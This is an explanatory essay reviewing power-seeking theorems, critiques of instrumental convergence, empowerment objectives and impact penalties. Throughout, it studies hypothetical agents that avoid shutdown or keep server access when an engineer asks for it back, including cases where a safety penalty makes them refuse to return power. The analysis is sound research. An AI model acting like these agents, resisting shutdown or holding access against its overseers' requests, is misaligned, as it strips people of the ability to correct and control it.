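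At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, not counting goals for which shutdown makes no difference. With nine repeatable states, that is at least 90%. Krakovna and Kramar assume, among other things, that the agent learns a goal at all, that it is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, and that no reward is negative. The last assumption is important because an agent that received a negative reward for every step it ran could well prefer to stop.

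### The observer's ignorance and the agent's

The formula for POWER averages the best result an agent could get, which is also how we calculated option value for the company with the spare server. But the company itself was uncertain, whereas the agents in the theorems know their reward functions. Here the uncertain party is an observer trying to predict what the agents will do.

For example, suppose the robot is at the fork with nine stations ahead and somebody closes one at random. Its POWER falls from 9/10 to 8/9, or by about 0.011. This loss is an average over two cases. Eight times out of nine, the robot was never going to visit the closed station, so it loses nothing. In the remaining case it has to settle for its second choice, at an average loss of 0.1. The observer averages over these cases because she doesn't know which station the robot prefers. The robot knows its preferred station,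 so it would accept any payment, however small, to have the other eight closed.

So an agent that knows its goal gives no weight to options it does not need for that goal. The theorems show that an agent with an unknown goal will probably choose an action that leaves many outcomes possible, because its favourite outcome is probably among them. They do not show that it will try to keep the other outcomes possible, and the robot gives up every alternative as soon as it leaves the fork.

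POWER is an average over possible goals, so an observer who knew the agent's goal would not need it. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. If every function in the distribution rewards only the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. An engineer who knows that an assistant wants only a working database can ask whether server access helps with that, and she learns nothing more from the fact that access would help with most other goals.

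An agent that is uncertain about its future goals has reason to keep options that its present goal does not need, but it would keep them as insurance rather than for their own sake.

The theorems do not rule out intrinsic value either. A designer could write a reward function that gives the robot a high reward for being at the fork because it has a choice there. But that is only one way to arrive at the same rewards, and the theorems do not make it more likely than the others. They neither assume nor imply that agents value options for their own sake. Anyone who expects AI systems to have that preference needs a separate argument, such as one about how training shapes what a system wants.

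### Three objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems do not show that AI systems are likely to seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad calls his first objection *premise shifting*. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown. Shutdown avoidance would help explain why people could not stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that any system would try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. POWER is also just the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. As Thorstad points out, an agent could seek it to drink green tea or save the whales.

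One reply is that the paper never claimed to prove this much, and explicitly denies having proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. The objection also matters less if the question is whether a cooperative agent would refuse to give something up. Refusing to be shut down is an example, whether or not it leads to catastrophe. A system that saves whales but can't be switched off would still be a problem for anyone who needed to switch it off.

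For the second objection, suppose we replace the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. It can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorems imply that entering is optimal for most reward functions. In the robot example, going right is optimal for 90% of random goals when there are nine stations on the right and one on the left. If we replace the left station with a network of 20 dream states, the figure falls to 9/29, or 31%.

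Thorstad sees two possible responses, both awkward. If agents would enter Dreamland, we could solve the shutdown problem by telling them about it. If they would not, because one dream is much like another, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and we can infer little from shutdown being a single state.

The second response seems better, and it damages the theorem more than the general idea. Counting states makes sense only if they differ in ways an agent might care about. A red car, for example, adds little to the freedom of somebody who already has a blue one. Outcomes in the outside world differ in many more of these ways than dreams about sheep do, so it remains plausible that few goals are best served by being switched off. But that judgment now depends on what agents are likely to care about, which the mathematics does not establish. Tarsney similarly holds that results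 which depend on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to the instrumental convergence thesis.

Thorstad's third objection is that permutations are *motivationally inert*. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most permutations of these numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on its actual values, not their permutations. Thorstad also doubts the possible reply that the agent could easily have had different values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he could not easily have had these values the other way round. Adding more crimes he could commit against her would not change this, even though each one adds more permutations that favour crime. Likewise, if an AI system can learn about morality and has been trained reasonably well, its preference for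 shutting down over harming people need not be a matter of luck.

This objection is strongest against the 2021 theorem, which permutes rewards over all states, including those that training has already shaped. Turner and colleagues anticipate part of it, accepting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but warning that it may be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar have a better reply, because they permute only the rewards of states that the agent never met in training. An agent's good behaviour in training does not by itself settle what it wants in those states, so its preferences there could more plausibly have been different.

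Their result still assumes that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. The CoinRun agent had learned about a single game, and its training gave it no reason to favour the coin over the end of the level. A system trained on much of what people have written has been trained on many descriptions of machines being switched off and of what people think about it. If it applies what it learned from them to new situations, the goals that make it accept shutdown could be much more likely than their share of the goals that fit the training, or much less likely if it learned the wrong lesson. Which happens depends on how training generalises, and we cannot learn that by counting goals.

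## From useful to pursued: results from decision theory

Even if more power could help an agent achieve most goals, the agent might never try to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather keep the time it would take and might well fail. To predict whether an agent will pursue something, we need to know what the agent would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed, and what else it could do.

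### Three claims

Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis moves directly from usefulness to pursuit. Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: there are some things that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue.
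- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue some things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad distinguishes what is useful to an agent from what it will pursue because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent would disempower humanity to achieve its goals only if it gave that harm far too little weight, or gave something else so much weight that the harm hardly counted.

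People often say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to acquire resources. Gallow points out that this could mean either that the resources would be useful to the system or that it would be rational for the system to pursue them. The first is easier to show, but only the second predicts behaviour. Some people reply that a superintelligent system would face such small drawbacks in acquiring resources that it would pursue them anyway. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. That seems only half right, because a more capable system might need less time and material for the same job whatever it wanted, although how much it minded using them would still depend on its goals.

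Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

### Desires chosen at random

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about what it wants. He assigns a random utility to every way the world might go. Each utility has the same average, is equally likely to fall a given amount above or below it, and is independent of the others.

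In what he calls a *grand world* decision, the description of an outcome includes what the agent did to get there. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might also mind interrupting the calculation to acquire more computers. It might like or dislike having access to a server, regardless of how it uses that access.

Suppose the agent makes a single choice. Gallow proves that for any two actions, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. We therefore can't predict anything about a choice between only two actions, but we can predict a little when there are three or more. The expected utility of an action with many possible results is an average of many unrelated numbers, so it tends to be close to the middle. An action with one certain result is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst.

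Gallow proves that when utilities follow a bell curve, an action's chance of being the best rises with the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible results. This square root is 1 for an action with a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin toss. An agent choosing between two certain results and a coin toss between two others will choose the toss about 30% of the time and each certain result about 35% of the time. If the toss is replaced with an action that could lead to any of a hundred results, the agent will choose that action about 25% of the time. The chance can't fall below 25% with three actions, because Gallow also proves that each action in a grand world decision with *n* actions has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best.

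So the agent has a mild bias towards leaving less to chance, but this doesn't clearly favour gaining power. An agent that made itself more intelligent would find it harder to predict its own later choices, and keeping a disruptive agent running may leave more to chance than stopping it.

### When one choice leads to others

Gallow then considers a series of choices. Each day, the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes, one plan takes the first prize and four wait for a later one. Since each plan leads to a particular prize with certainty, each is equally likely to be the best. The agent therefore has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day.

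This reasoning applies to a *resolute* agent, which picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and takes that into account. It compares the first prize with the best of the others, and the first prize is better only one time in five, so it also has an 80% chance of waiting. In other decisions, the two kinds of agent may differ.

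Gallow concludes that, all else equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that allow it more choices later. The "all else equal" condition matters because an action that leads to more choices might also leave more to chance, which would make the agent less likely to take it.

Similar reasoning gives a bias towards preserving desires. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will certainly lead it to choose *a*. If it keeps them, it gets whichever of the two it now prefers, whereas changing them can only result in *a* with altered desires. When the utilities of these three results come from the same distribution, the agent will keep its desires two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, 2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require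 an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result is compatible with this, since he claims only that preservation is more likely than change in many decisions.

### More choices without more power

Gallow denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards power or survival. Suppose an agent can either end a game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to five rounds. There are six plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. An agent equally likely to choose any plan would therefore have a five in six chance of playing at least once, even though an agent that played every round would have only a 40% chance of surviving. Playing makes more choices possible but does not guarantee them, and it means the agent can no longer be sure of staying alive.

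It is also unclear whether an agent with this bias would want to get rid of people. Other agents tend to force decisions on it, so a future without them might involve fewer choices. Even when a bias makes an action more likely, the action may still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

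When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* for comment, a reader argued that most agents with random desires would start by gaining technology or resources, which would give them more control later. Gallow replied that such cases involve two opposing biases. More plans may begin with a step that gains power, but these plans may also be less predictable, and he did not know which bias would be stronger.

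The reader then objected that comparing whole plans in pairs can hide what they have in common. An agent could be equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, even though almost all the plans that turn out to be best begin with the agent improving its technology. The reader thought this could happen without either of Gallow's biases.

Suppose an agent about to paint a wall can either start now with one of two almost identical greys or first fetch some red and blue paint. If the utilities it assigns to the four paints are unrelated, it has a 50% chance of fetching the red and blue. But an agent that cares about colour will probably value the two greys about equally. It then has only three different utilities, and the highest is for red or blue two times out of three. The agent is still as likely to prefer grey to red as red to grey.

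Neither bias applies to the painter, because each first step leads to two plans and the result of every plan is certain. The difference comes entirely from dropping the assumption that similar outcomes have unrelated utilities, an assumption other readers also criticised. Technology and resources often let an agent reach outcomes that differ more from each other, so Gallow's failure to find a bias towards them is weak evidence that there is none.

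### Power as a range of lotteries

Under Tarsney's definition, an agent has more power in a situation where it can choose from a wider range of *lotteries*, regardless of how many choices it has. A lottery gives each possible final outcome a probability, such as a 70% chance of a working database and a 30% chance of a ruined one. Each strategy the agent could follow leads to some lottery.

He also assumes less about the agent's desires. He requires only that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves a utility function equally likely, that every range of utility functions is possible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. The utilities need not be independent or follow a bell curve.

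Suppose such an agent has to choose between two situations. A ranking of situations is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it is certain to. This must hold for every distribution of desires that meets the three conditions. Tarsney considers four ways to rank situations by power:

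| One situation gives more power than another if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| *Inclusion*: it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| *Interiority*: it offers all the same lotteries, with room to adjust each one in every direction | Absolute |
| *Permuted inclusion*: it meets the condition for inclusion after we swap some outcomes | Weak |
| *Permuted interiority*: it meets the condition for interiority after we swap some outcomes | Strict |

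The proof for inclusion first notes that an agent in the larger situation can still choose whatever it liked best in the smaller one. It therefore never prefers the smaller situation, and if it is indifferent, it picks at random. The proof must then show that some agents strictly prefer the larger situation. Since an agent can toss coins between strategies, the lotteries available in the smaller situation form a convex set, meaning a shape without dents. For any lottery outside this set, some utility function ranks it above every lottery inside. Slightly different utility functions do the same, so together they have a probability above zero. An agent with a randomly drawn utility function is therefore more likely to choose the larger situation than the smaller one.

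Under interiority, the agent can start from its favourite lottery in the smaller situation and, in the larger one, move a little probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it can move some from a worse outcome to a better one, so it always does better in the larger situation.

Permuted inclusion is weaker because the additional lotteries may be useful only to agents that would have chosen the situation even without them. In an example from Tarsney with three outcomes, one situation offers a single lottery, with chances (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). A second situation offers a choice of two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second situation has more power in the permuted sense, since swapping the first two outcomes turns the single lottery into the first of these two. But agents that prefer the first outcome to the second will choose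 the first situation, and agents with the opposite preference will choose the second. Neither preference is more likely, so neither situation is more likely to be chosen.

Thorstad used Dreamland to object that adding trivially different outcomes changes the result. This objection applies to the permuted versions but not to the proofs for inclusion and interiority, which do not use the assumption about swapping utilities.

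### What an agent would risk for more power

An agent will sometimes pay for more power, or run a risk to get it. Suppose that it faces three outcomes with equal chances and no control over them. With more power, it could move up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. But trying to get this power might fail and leave it with an outcome worth 0. The highest risk it would accept depends on what it wants:

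| Utilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility now | With more power | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 13% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 23% |

All three agents want the additional power, because the larger situation meets the condition for interiority. If the risk were 20%, only the last agent would pursue it, and at 25%, none would. "Absolutely convergent" therefore means only that every agent would choose more power if getting it had no downside.

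Tarsney applies the same definitions to other goals that Bostrom considered convergent. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so only one lottery remains. If the agent could produce that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, surviving gives it more power by inclusion, and usually by interiority too. Free information never removes a lottery, which connects this approach to Good's theorem. Money, energy and computing power may let an agent adjust probabilities in every direction, though Tarsney regards this as more of an idealisation.

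### Why power cannot rank every situation

Most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to get others, so none of these four rankings may apply. A more complete ranking can't solve this. To see why, suppose there are ten outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them and gets the other nine with equal chances. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one to 25%, and the other nine share the rest equally. Consider two kinds of agent, each of which values every outcome at either 1 or 0:

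| Agent | Rule one out | Make one more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Tarsney's three conditions allow one distribution in which almost all agents are easy to please and another in which almost all are hard to please. Whether a complete ranking put one of the two situations first or ranked them equal, it would be wrong about the likely choice for some distribution. Turner and colleagues' POWER gives every situation a number, but only after we choose a distribution of goals.

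The exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could be in a better situation. Near-absolute power is almost as good, so Tarsney thinks it would tempt most agents if they had a good chance of getting it. They might still decline if they expected to do well without it, or if they would have to give up too much to pursue it.

Suppose an attempt to gain absolute power leads to an agent's best outcome (utility 1) if it succeeds and its worst (utility 0) if it fails. The agent should then try only if its chance of success is higher than the utility it expects without trying. An agent that expects 0.3 would try with a 40% chance of success, while one that expects 0.95 would need a chance above 95%. In a world like ours, with many powerful people and organisations, few agents could come close to absolute power, and Tarsney thinks we might learn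 relatively little from the convergence results about how agents would behave.

### Liking or disliking the option itself

So far, agents have valued power only for the outcomes it makes available. Tarsney also considers agents with preferences about their own actions. If an agent can have an arbitrarily strong aversion to seeking power, there is no situation in which we can be certain it will seek power, so no goal is absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about the agent, he thinks it natural to suppose that an intrinsic aversion to seeking power is as likely as an intrinsic attraction. Agents with these preferences might therefore be more likely, on balance, to choose power.

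We can check this with a simple model. An agent can accept one outcome now or keep a choice between two others, and the three utilities are independent draws from the same bell curve. The agent keeps the choice two times out of three. Now suppose the agent also values having the choice, positively or negatively, and this value is drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. If this value varies as much between agents as the utility of an outcome does, agents keep the choice about 63% of the time, and if it varies three times as much, about 57%. Stronger attitudes toward having the choice bring the rate closer to half, but not below it.

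Half of the agents in the model value options for their own sake, but only because we assumed that liking and disliking options were equally likely. The model therefore gives no reason to expect that an agent will value options in this way. Evidence about how a particular system acquired its preferences could make either attitude much more likely.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related objection to results that assume almost nothing about an AI system's designers. Such results describe what might happen if nobody used any judgment in designing the system, when we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. Gallow's and Tarsney's agents help show what follows from rationality alone, but the probabilities derived from them are not forecasts about real systems.

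### The engineer's request

Suppose nobody has asked the assistant to return its server access, and keeping it takes no effort or resources. The assistant can still bring about any result it could have brought about without the access, because it can leave the access unused. Keeping the access is therefore at least as good as returning it for every goal that does not concern the access itself.

Once the engineer asks the assistant to give up the access, keeping it rules out the outcome in which the assistant did as she asked. Each choice now allows an outcome that the other doesn't, so an assistant that cares about her request may have reason to give up the access.

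In the earlier example, the access was worth 0.1 to the assistant as insurance against a fault. If doing as the engineer asks is worth 0.2 to the assistant, it will hand the access back when she asks, although it would have kept the access if she had never asked.

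## Objectives that reward an agent for having options

A designer can make an agent value open options for their own sake by writing that preference into its objective, so the agent doesn't have to learn it in training. Researchers have built such agents since 2005, most of them small and simulated. Their behavior depends a good deal on how the objective counts options and whose options it counts.

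### Options measured in bits

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) sought a utility function that would suit any animal or robot, whatever its task. They noticed that players of the board game Othello do well to keep many moves available, and that having money or high rank also gives an agent more options. They proposed *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what its sensors register later.

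The mathematics comes from the theory of communication. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's next *n* actions, A, as a message that it sends into the world, and the reading of its sensors afterwards, S, as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the *capacity* of this channel, meaning the most information the agent could get through it:

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the later reading, in bits. H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might assign probabilities to its actions.

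If every sequence of actions has only one possible result, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent walled into one cell of a grid can reach only that cell, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. On an open grid, where it can stay put or step in any of four directions, it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. It can reach 13 cells in two steps (3.70 bits) and 61 in five (5.93 bits).

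Results the agent can't control add nothing. Suppose it has two buttons, each meant to light a different lamp. If the buttons always work, the agent has 1 bit. If one press in ten lights the wrong lamp, it has about 0.53 bits. If the lamps light at random, it has 0 bits, even though it still has two buttons to press.

Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes the measure as covering what an agent may, but need not, change. An agent with this objective therefore gives weight to options it is certain never to take, while the standard model of option value gives them none.

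People who reward agents for having options usually do so because they expect options to be useful for achieving other goals. In *Empowerment – an Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes without working out how a corkscrew might change their lives, and Salge and colleagues suggest that a general liking for options could spare animals such calculations. But an agent that maximises empowerment need not believe that its options will be useful.

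### What empowerment leads agents to do

Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of their grid. If the agent can't move the box, its empowerment is slightly lower near the box, which blocks some paths. If it can push the box and see where the box is, its five-step empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can bring about many combinations of its position and the box's. If it can push the box but not see it, the box doesn't affect its empowerment. A designer can therefore determine which options matter to the agent by choosing what it senses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice an explicit part of the definition, with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

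In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), the same researchers simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top. At each step, a controller could push the cart left or right with a fixed force. It calculated how much empowerment the cart would have over the ten steps after each push, and chose the push that led to more. The controller kept the pole balanced, though nobody had given it that task. Once the pole leans too far, it will fall whatever the cart does, and empowerment drops to zero.

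An agent that simply wanted the pole upright would do much the same, so this result is not very clear evidence of an unusual motive. *Empowerment* (2005), also by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives a better example, an animal living in complete darkness. If eyes take resources to maintain, selection for empowerment would get rid of them. But if the animal can also make a flash that it can see, selection for empowerment would keep both the eyes and the flash, and the animal would spend resources on them even if the flash had no instrumental value.

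A dead agent has zero empowerment because it can no longer affect anything. Salge and colleagues see this as a natural source of "death aversion". They also warn that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal that leaves it with few options, such as one at the dead end of a maze.

The agent's preferences also depend on how far ahead it looks. With a horizon of one step, a cell in the middle of a small room is as good as one in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps in a maze of 100 cells, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so it has no preference about where it stands. An agent with a long horizon minds losing an option only if it couldn't get the option back within that horizon. If the AI assistant from the earlier examples could recover its server access just by asking, it would lose little by this measure if it handed the access over. A promise to restore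 access only when a fault appears would not help as much, because the assistant can't cause a fault by any legitimate action.

### The price of giving options back

An agent that counts its options, as in Pattanaik and Xu's ranking, loses the same amount with each one it gives up. Under a logarithmic count, the loss depends on the proportion:

| Options before | Options after | Loss under a plain count | Loss under a logarithmic count |
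|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 1 | 0.0014 bits |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |

An agent that gives up half of its options loses one bit, however many it has. If the options are separate alternatives, like destinations, an agent with a great many could therefore give up most of them with little loss, and would resist only near the end. But options often combine. Suppose the assistant controls ten servers and can leave each one on or off. It can bring about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so it has 10 bits. Each server it returns halves the number of combinations and removes one bit, so the number of bits always equals the number of servers it still controls.

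If each bit is worth 0.1 to the assistant and doing as the engineer asks is worth 0.2, it will return the servers if she asks for them one at a time, but refuse if she asks for three at once, because it would lose 0.3 and gain only 0.2.

### Agents that want to use their options

Agents that follow the *maximum occupancy principle* have no task and no external reward. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that such an agent should try to take as wide a variety of paths through the world as it can, for as long as it can. They define the value of a state *s* as

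*V*(*s*) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (α H(A|*s*ₜ) + β H(S′|*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ))]

H(A|*s*ₜ) measures how unpredictable the agent's action is at step *t*, and H(S′|*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) measures how unpredictable the next state is after that action. The weights α and β set how much each term counts, and γ is the discount rate. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the principle as inverting the usual view, in which curiosity serves reward. Under this principle, food and other rewards matter only because they keep the agent moving.

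With α = 1 and β = 0, an agent that always has *k* actions available can expect a discounted return of ln *k*/(1 − γ), which is 0 if it has only one action. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(γ*V*), where *V* is the value of the state it leads to. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can either enter a room where it will always have four actions or switch itself off for good. The room is worth 13.9 and switching off is worth 0, so the agent will switch itself off about once in 262,000 times. If the alternative is a room where it will always have two actions, the agent will choose that room about once in 513 times.

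In the simulations, an agent lived in four connected rooms, each with food in one corner, and used one unit of energy per step. When its energy was low, it went straight to the food. Otherwise it roamed, eventually visiting all four rooms. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time beside one of the food sources, even though Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had added enough random actions to make it live as long as the first agent.

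They also simulated a mouse whose food a cat could block. The mouse lured the cat around an obstacle and then ran to the food. It went clockwise about as often as counterclockwise, whereas a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise in up to 90% of cases. In a simulation of a pole on a cart, their agent swung the pole from side to side, while an empowerment agent kept it close to upright. In a grid with rooms, the empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. More recently, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extended the principle to agents that cannot observe everything. These agents switch between looking for food and exploring, depending on their energy and their beliefs.

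An empowerment agent can hold an option forever without taking it, whereas a maximum-occupancy agent wants options in order to use them, and its best policy gives every available action some chance of being chosen. Ahn and Sarver's test is whether an agent gives something up for options it never chooses. By that test, a maximum-occupancy agent would show no sign of valuing availability for its own sake. Yet it would resist losing an option even if all it wanted from that option was one more thing to do.

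The designer can remove this preference with a small change to the formula, rewarding the agent for acting close to uniformly at random. The reward at each step becomes H(A|*s*) − ln *k*, where *k* is the number of available actions. Its maximum is 0, which the agent gets by choosing uniformly at random, whether among two actions or two hundred. The agent still behaves variably, but it no longer has a reason to prefer places with more actions.

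### Bonuses that change nothing

Designers often give a learning agent extra rewards to speed up its training, a practice known as *reward shaping*. These bonuses can lead to unintended behavior. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, but a bonus that seemed reasonable led it to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Let Φ(*s*) be any score for a state, such as the number of options available there, and pay the agent

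γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

at each step. A bonus of this form, which they call *potential-based*, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It is also the only form that guarantees this in every environment. In the simplest case, without discounting, a Brown University (2024) lecture explains the idea in terms of loops: an agent that returns to where it started must have earned nothing on the way.

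We can check this by adding up the discounted Φ terms. The γΦ added when the agent arrives in a state cancels the Φ subtracted at the next step, when it leaves. Over an endless run, only −Φ(starting state) remains, which is the same whatever the agent does.

For example, let Φ be 1 while the assistant has access to the server and 0 when it doesn't, with γ = 0.9. If it hands the access back immediately, it receives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 and nothing after that. If it keeps the access forever, it receives 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 at every step, which also adds up to −1 after discounting. So the bonus gives the assistant no reason to prefer either choice.

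A standing bonus instead gives the assistant Φ itself after every step, so keeping the access is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 in total, and handing it back is worth 0. An assistant that gained 5 from doing as the engineer asked would therefore keep the access, whereas it would hand it back under the potential-based bonus. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes the same contrast for walking robots, which can be rewarded either for their current value of Φ or for improving it.

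A bonus for options in an agent's code therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent values options for their own sake. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that, for several common learning methods, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. A potential-based bonus for options thus works like an initial guess that options will be useful, which the agent can unlearn from experience.

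The shaping bonus could still make an agent favor open options in two ways. First, the theorem is about optimal policies, so an agent whose training stops early may not have unlearned the initial guess that options are valuable. Second, if training consists of episodes that end after *T* steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(starting state). Unless the designer sets Φ to the same value at the end of every episode, the agent gets more reward by finishing with its options intact.

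### Penalties for changing what is possible

Some safety researchers have used measures of an agent's options to make it more careful. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues penalise an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, so it is penalised even if its designers never mentioned the vase.

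Turner's *attainable utility preservation* instead compares how well the agent could do at a range of other goals. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward it could collect for goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets it out, the agent pays a penalty proportional to

Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

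where *a*₀ is a baseline action, typically doing nothing. The other goals need not be ones that anybody has. In Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), randomly generated goals were enough to make agents in small grid worlds behave conservatively and still do their tasks, and the method compared favourably with one that preserved reachability. A plausible reason is that many different goals depend on the same few things, such as a clear path.

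The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. This makes a difference to how an agent treats its own power. Suppose that with its present access, the assistant could achieve 4, 5 and 6 on three other goals. The table divides each penalty by the total of 15:

| Action | Attainable on each goal | Any change | Losses only | Gains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
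| Take over a second server | 5, 5, 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hand back the access | 3, 5, 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

A penalty on losses alone does not discourage the assistant from taking a second server. Turner's penalty does, but it discourages handing back the first server just as much. If the designer doubled the penalty to make the assistant more cautious, the penalty for returning the access would be 0.4, and an assistant that valued the engineer's request at 0.2 would keep the access. So a rule intended to prevent agents from seeking power can make them keep the power they have. The problem disappears if the engineer would revoke the access anyway, since doing nothing would then lead to the same loss.

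Counting only gains would also solve the problem, but then the assistant could delete the customers' data without penalty. The difficulty is that all three rules use the agent's own abilities to stand for both what people can do with the world, which we want the agent to preserve, and the agent's power, which we want it to give up when asked.

*Calibrating Conservatism* addresses the separate problem of how strong the penalty should be. It replaces the *Q*-values with other scores and adjusts the penalty's strength as the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This should help avoid a penalty that is far too weak or too strong, though someone still has to decide whether keeping access counts as undesirable.

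### Other people's options

Salge and colleagues report that when several agents each maximise only their own empowerment, all of them can benefit, but in some settings one can gain only at another's expense. An agent could instead protect or increase the options of the people around it. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed in 2017 that a robot should also take account of its human partner's empowerment. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) lists protecting that partner among the intended benefits.

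The main attraction of rewarding a robot for increasing a person's options is that the robot doesn't need to know what she wants. Suppose she is walking towards a corridor with five locked doors. If the robot guesses which room she wants, it may unlock the wrong door. Unlocking all five avoids the need to guess and raises the measure of her options from 0 bits to 2.32.

Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020), in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, added human empowerment to an assistant's reward and compared this assistant with ones that inferred the person's goal. Their assistant did better when the goal was ambiguous or the list of possible goals was wrong. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute for continuous movement, so they used a simpler substitute when testing the assistant with people steering a simulated craft. Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without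 Inferring Rewards*, developed a way to estimate a similar quantity in larger environments and applied it to Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that channel capacity does not account for people's limited rationality, whether they achieve their goals, or how to combine the interests of several people. Having a hundred options is little use to someone who can't work out which one to choose. And if a robot doubles one person's options from 512 to 1,024 while halving another's from 4 to 2, their total in bits is unchanged, though most people would object to the change.

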